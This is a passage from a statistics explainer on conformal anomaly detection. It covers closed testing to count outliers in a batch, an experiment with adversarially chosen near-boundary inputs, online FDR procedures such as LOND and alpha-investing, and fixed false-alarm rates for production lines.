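A batch of 10,000 has too many subsets to test one by one, but shortcuts exist for several tests, including Simes's and Fisher's. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2026) uses them in a method that also chooses the classifier and the global test from the data. The method makes this choice without using information about which inputs belong to the calibration set and which to the test batch, so the choice doesn't invalidate the bound. Trying every combination of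 classifier and global test and reporting the best result produced too many false alarms.

They tested it on simulated particle collisions, with 10,000 events to examine and 1,000 for calibration. It gave much more informative counts than BH at a 10% FDR, particularly with Fisher's rule or the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which amounts to averaging the conformal p-values. Part of BH's difficulty must come from the small calibration set, since with these numbers BH can flag either no events or at least 100.

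Counting can also reveal anomalies that look normal individually. In another experiment, Magnani and colleagues simulated an adversary who repeatedly generated three normal inputs and kept the one closest to a detector's decision boundary. None of these inputs had an extreme score, but as a group their scores varied too little. Fisher's, Simes's and the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney tests all failed to detect them, but a test that learned the shape of the score distribution from the data did.

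### Streams of inputs

BH needs the whole batch before it can decide anything. Online procedures control the FDR while deciding about each input as it arrives. One simple procedure, called LOND, starts with a list of non-negative numbers g₁, g₂, ... that add up to 1. For an FDR target of q, the cutoff for input t is

q × g_t × (D + 1),

where D is the number of inputs flagged so far. The proof is short if each normal input's p-value is valid whatever happened earlier. When LOND flags a normal input, the final list has at least D + 1 members, so this input adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the false share. LOND flags it with probability at most q × g_t × (D + 1). Its expected contribution is therefore at most q × g_t, and these contributions add up to at most q.

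The proof's condition fails when the p-values share a calibration set, because earlier p-values give information about whether that set was a lucky draw. With calibration-conditional p-values, the condition holds with high probability.

The lower limit on conformal p-values is a more serious obstacle. With 999 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 0.001. At a 10% target, q × g_t can reach 0.001 for at most 100 inputs, whatever values of g_t the designer chooses. If LOND flags none of those inputs, it can never flag anything.

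More powerful online procedures, such as alpha-investing, start with an allowance for error. Each test uses some of it, and each alarm restores some. *e-GAI* (2025) builds a procedure of this kind from e-values instead of p-values. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) studies procedures that use feedback, such as inspectors' verdicts on flagged inputs. Any procedure with a limited allowance has difficulty during a long run without anomalies, because it keeps using the allowance without restoring it.

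Another option is to collect inputs for an hour and run BH on each hour's batch. This controls the FDR within each batch but not over the day. If all the day's defects occur in one hour, each of the other 23 hours has up to a 10% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

A fixed false alarm rate is often more practical for a production line where defects are rare and decisions are immediate. At a level of 0.5%, the operator can expect about 50 false alarms per 10,000 normal photographs, regardless of how many defects there are or the order they arrive in.
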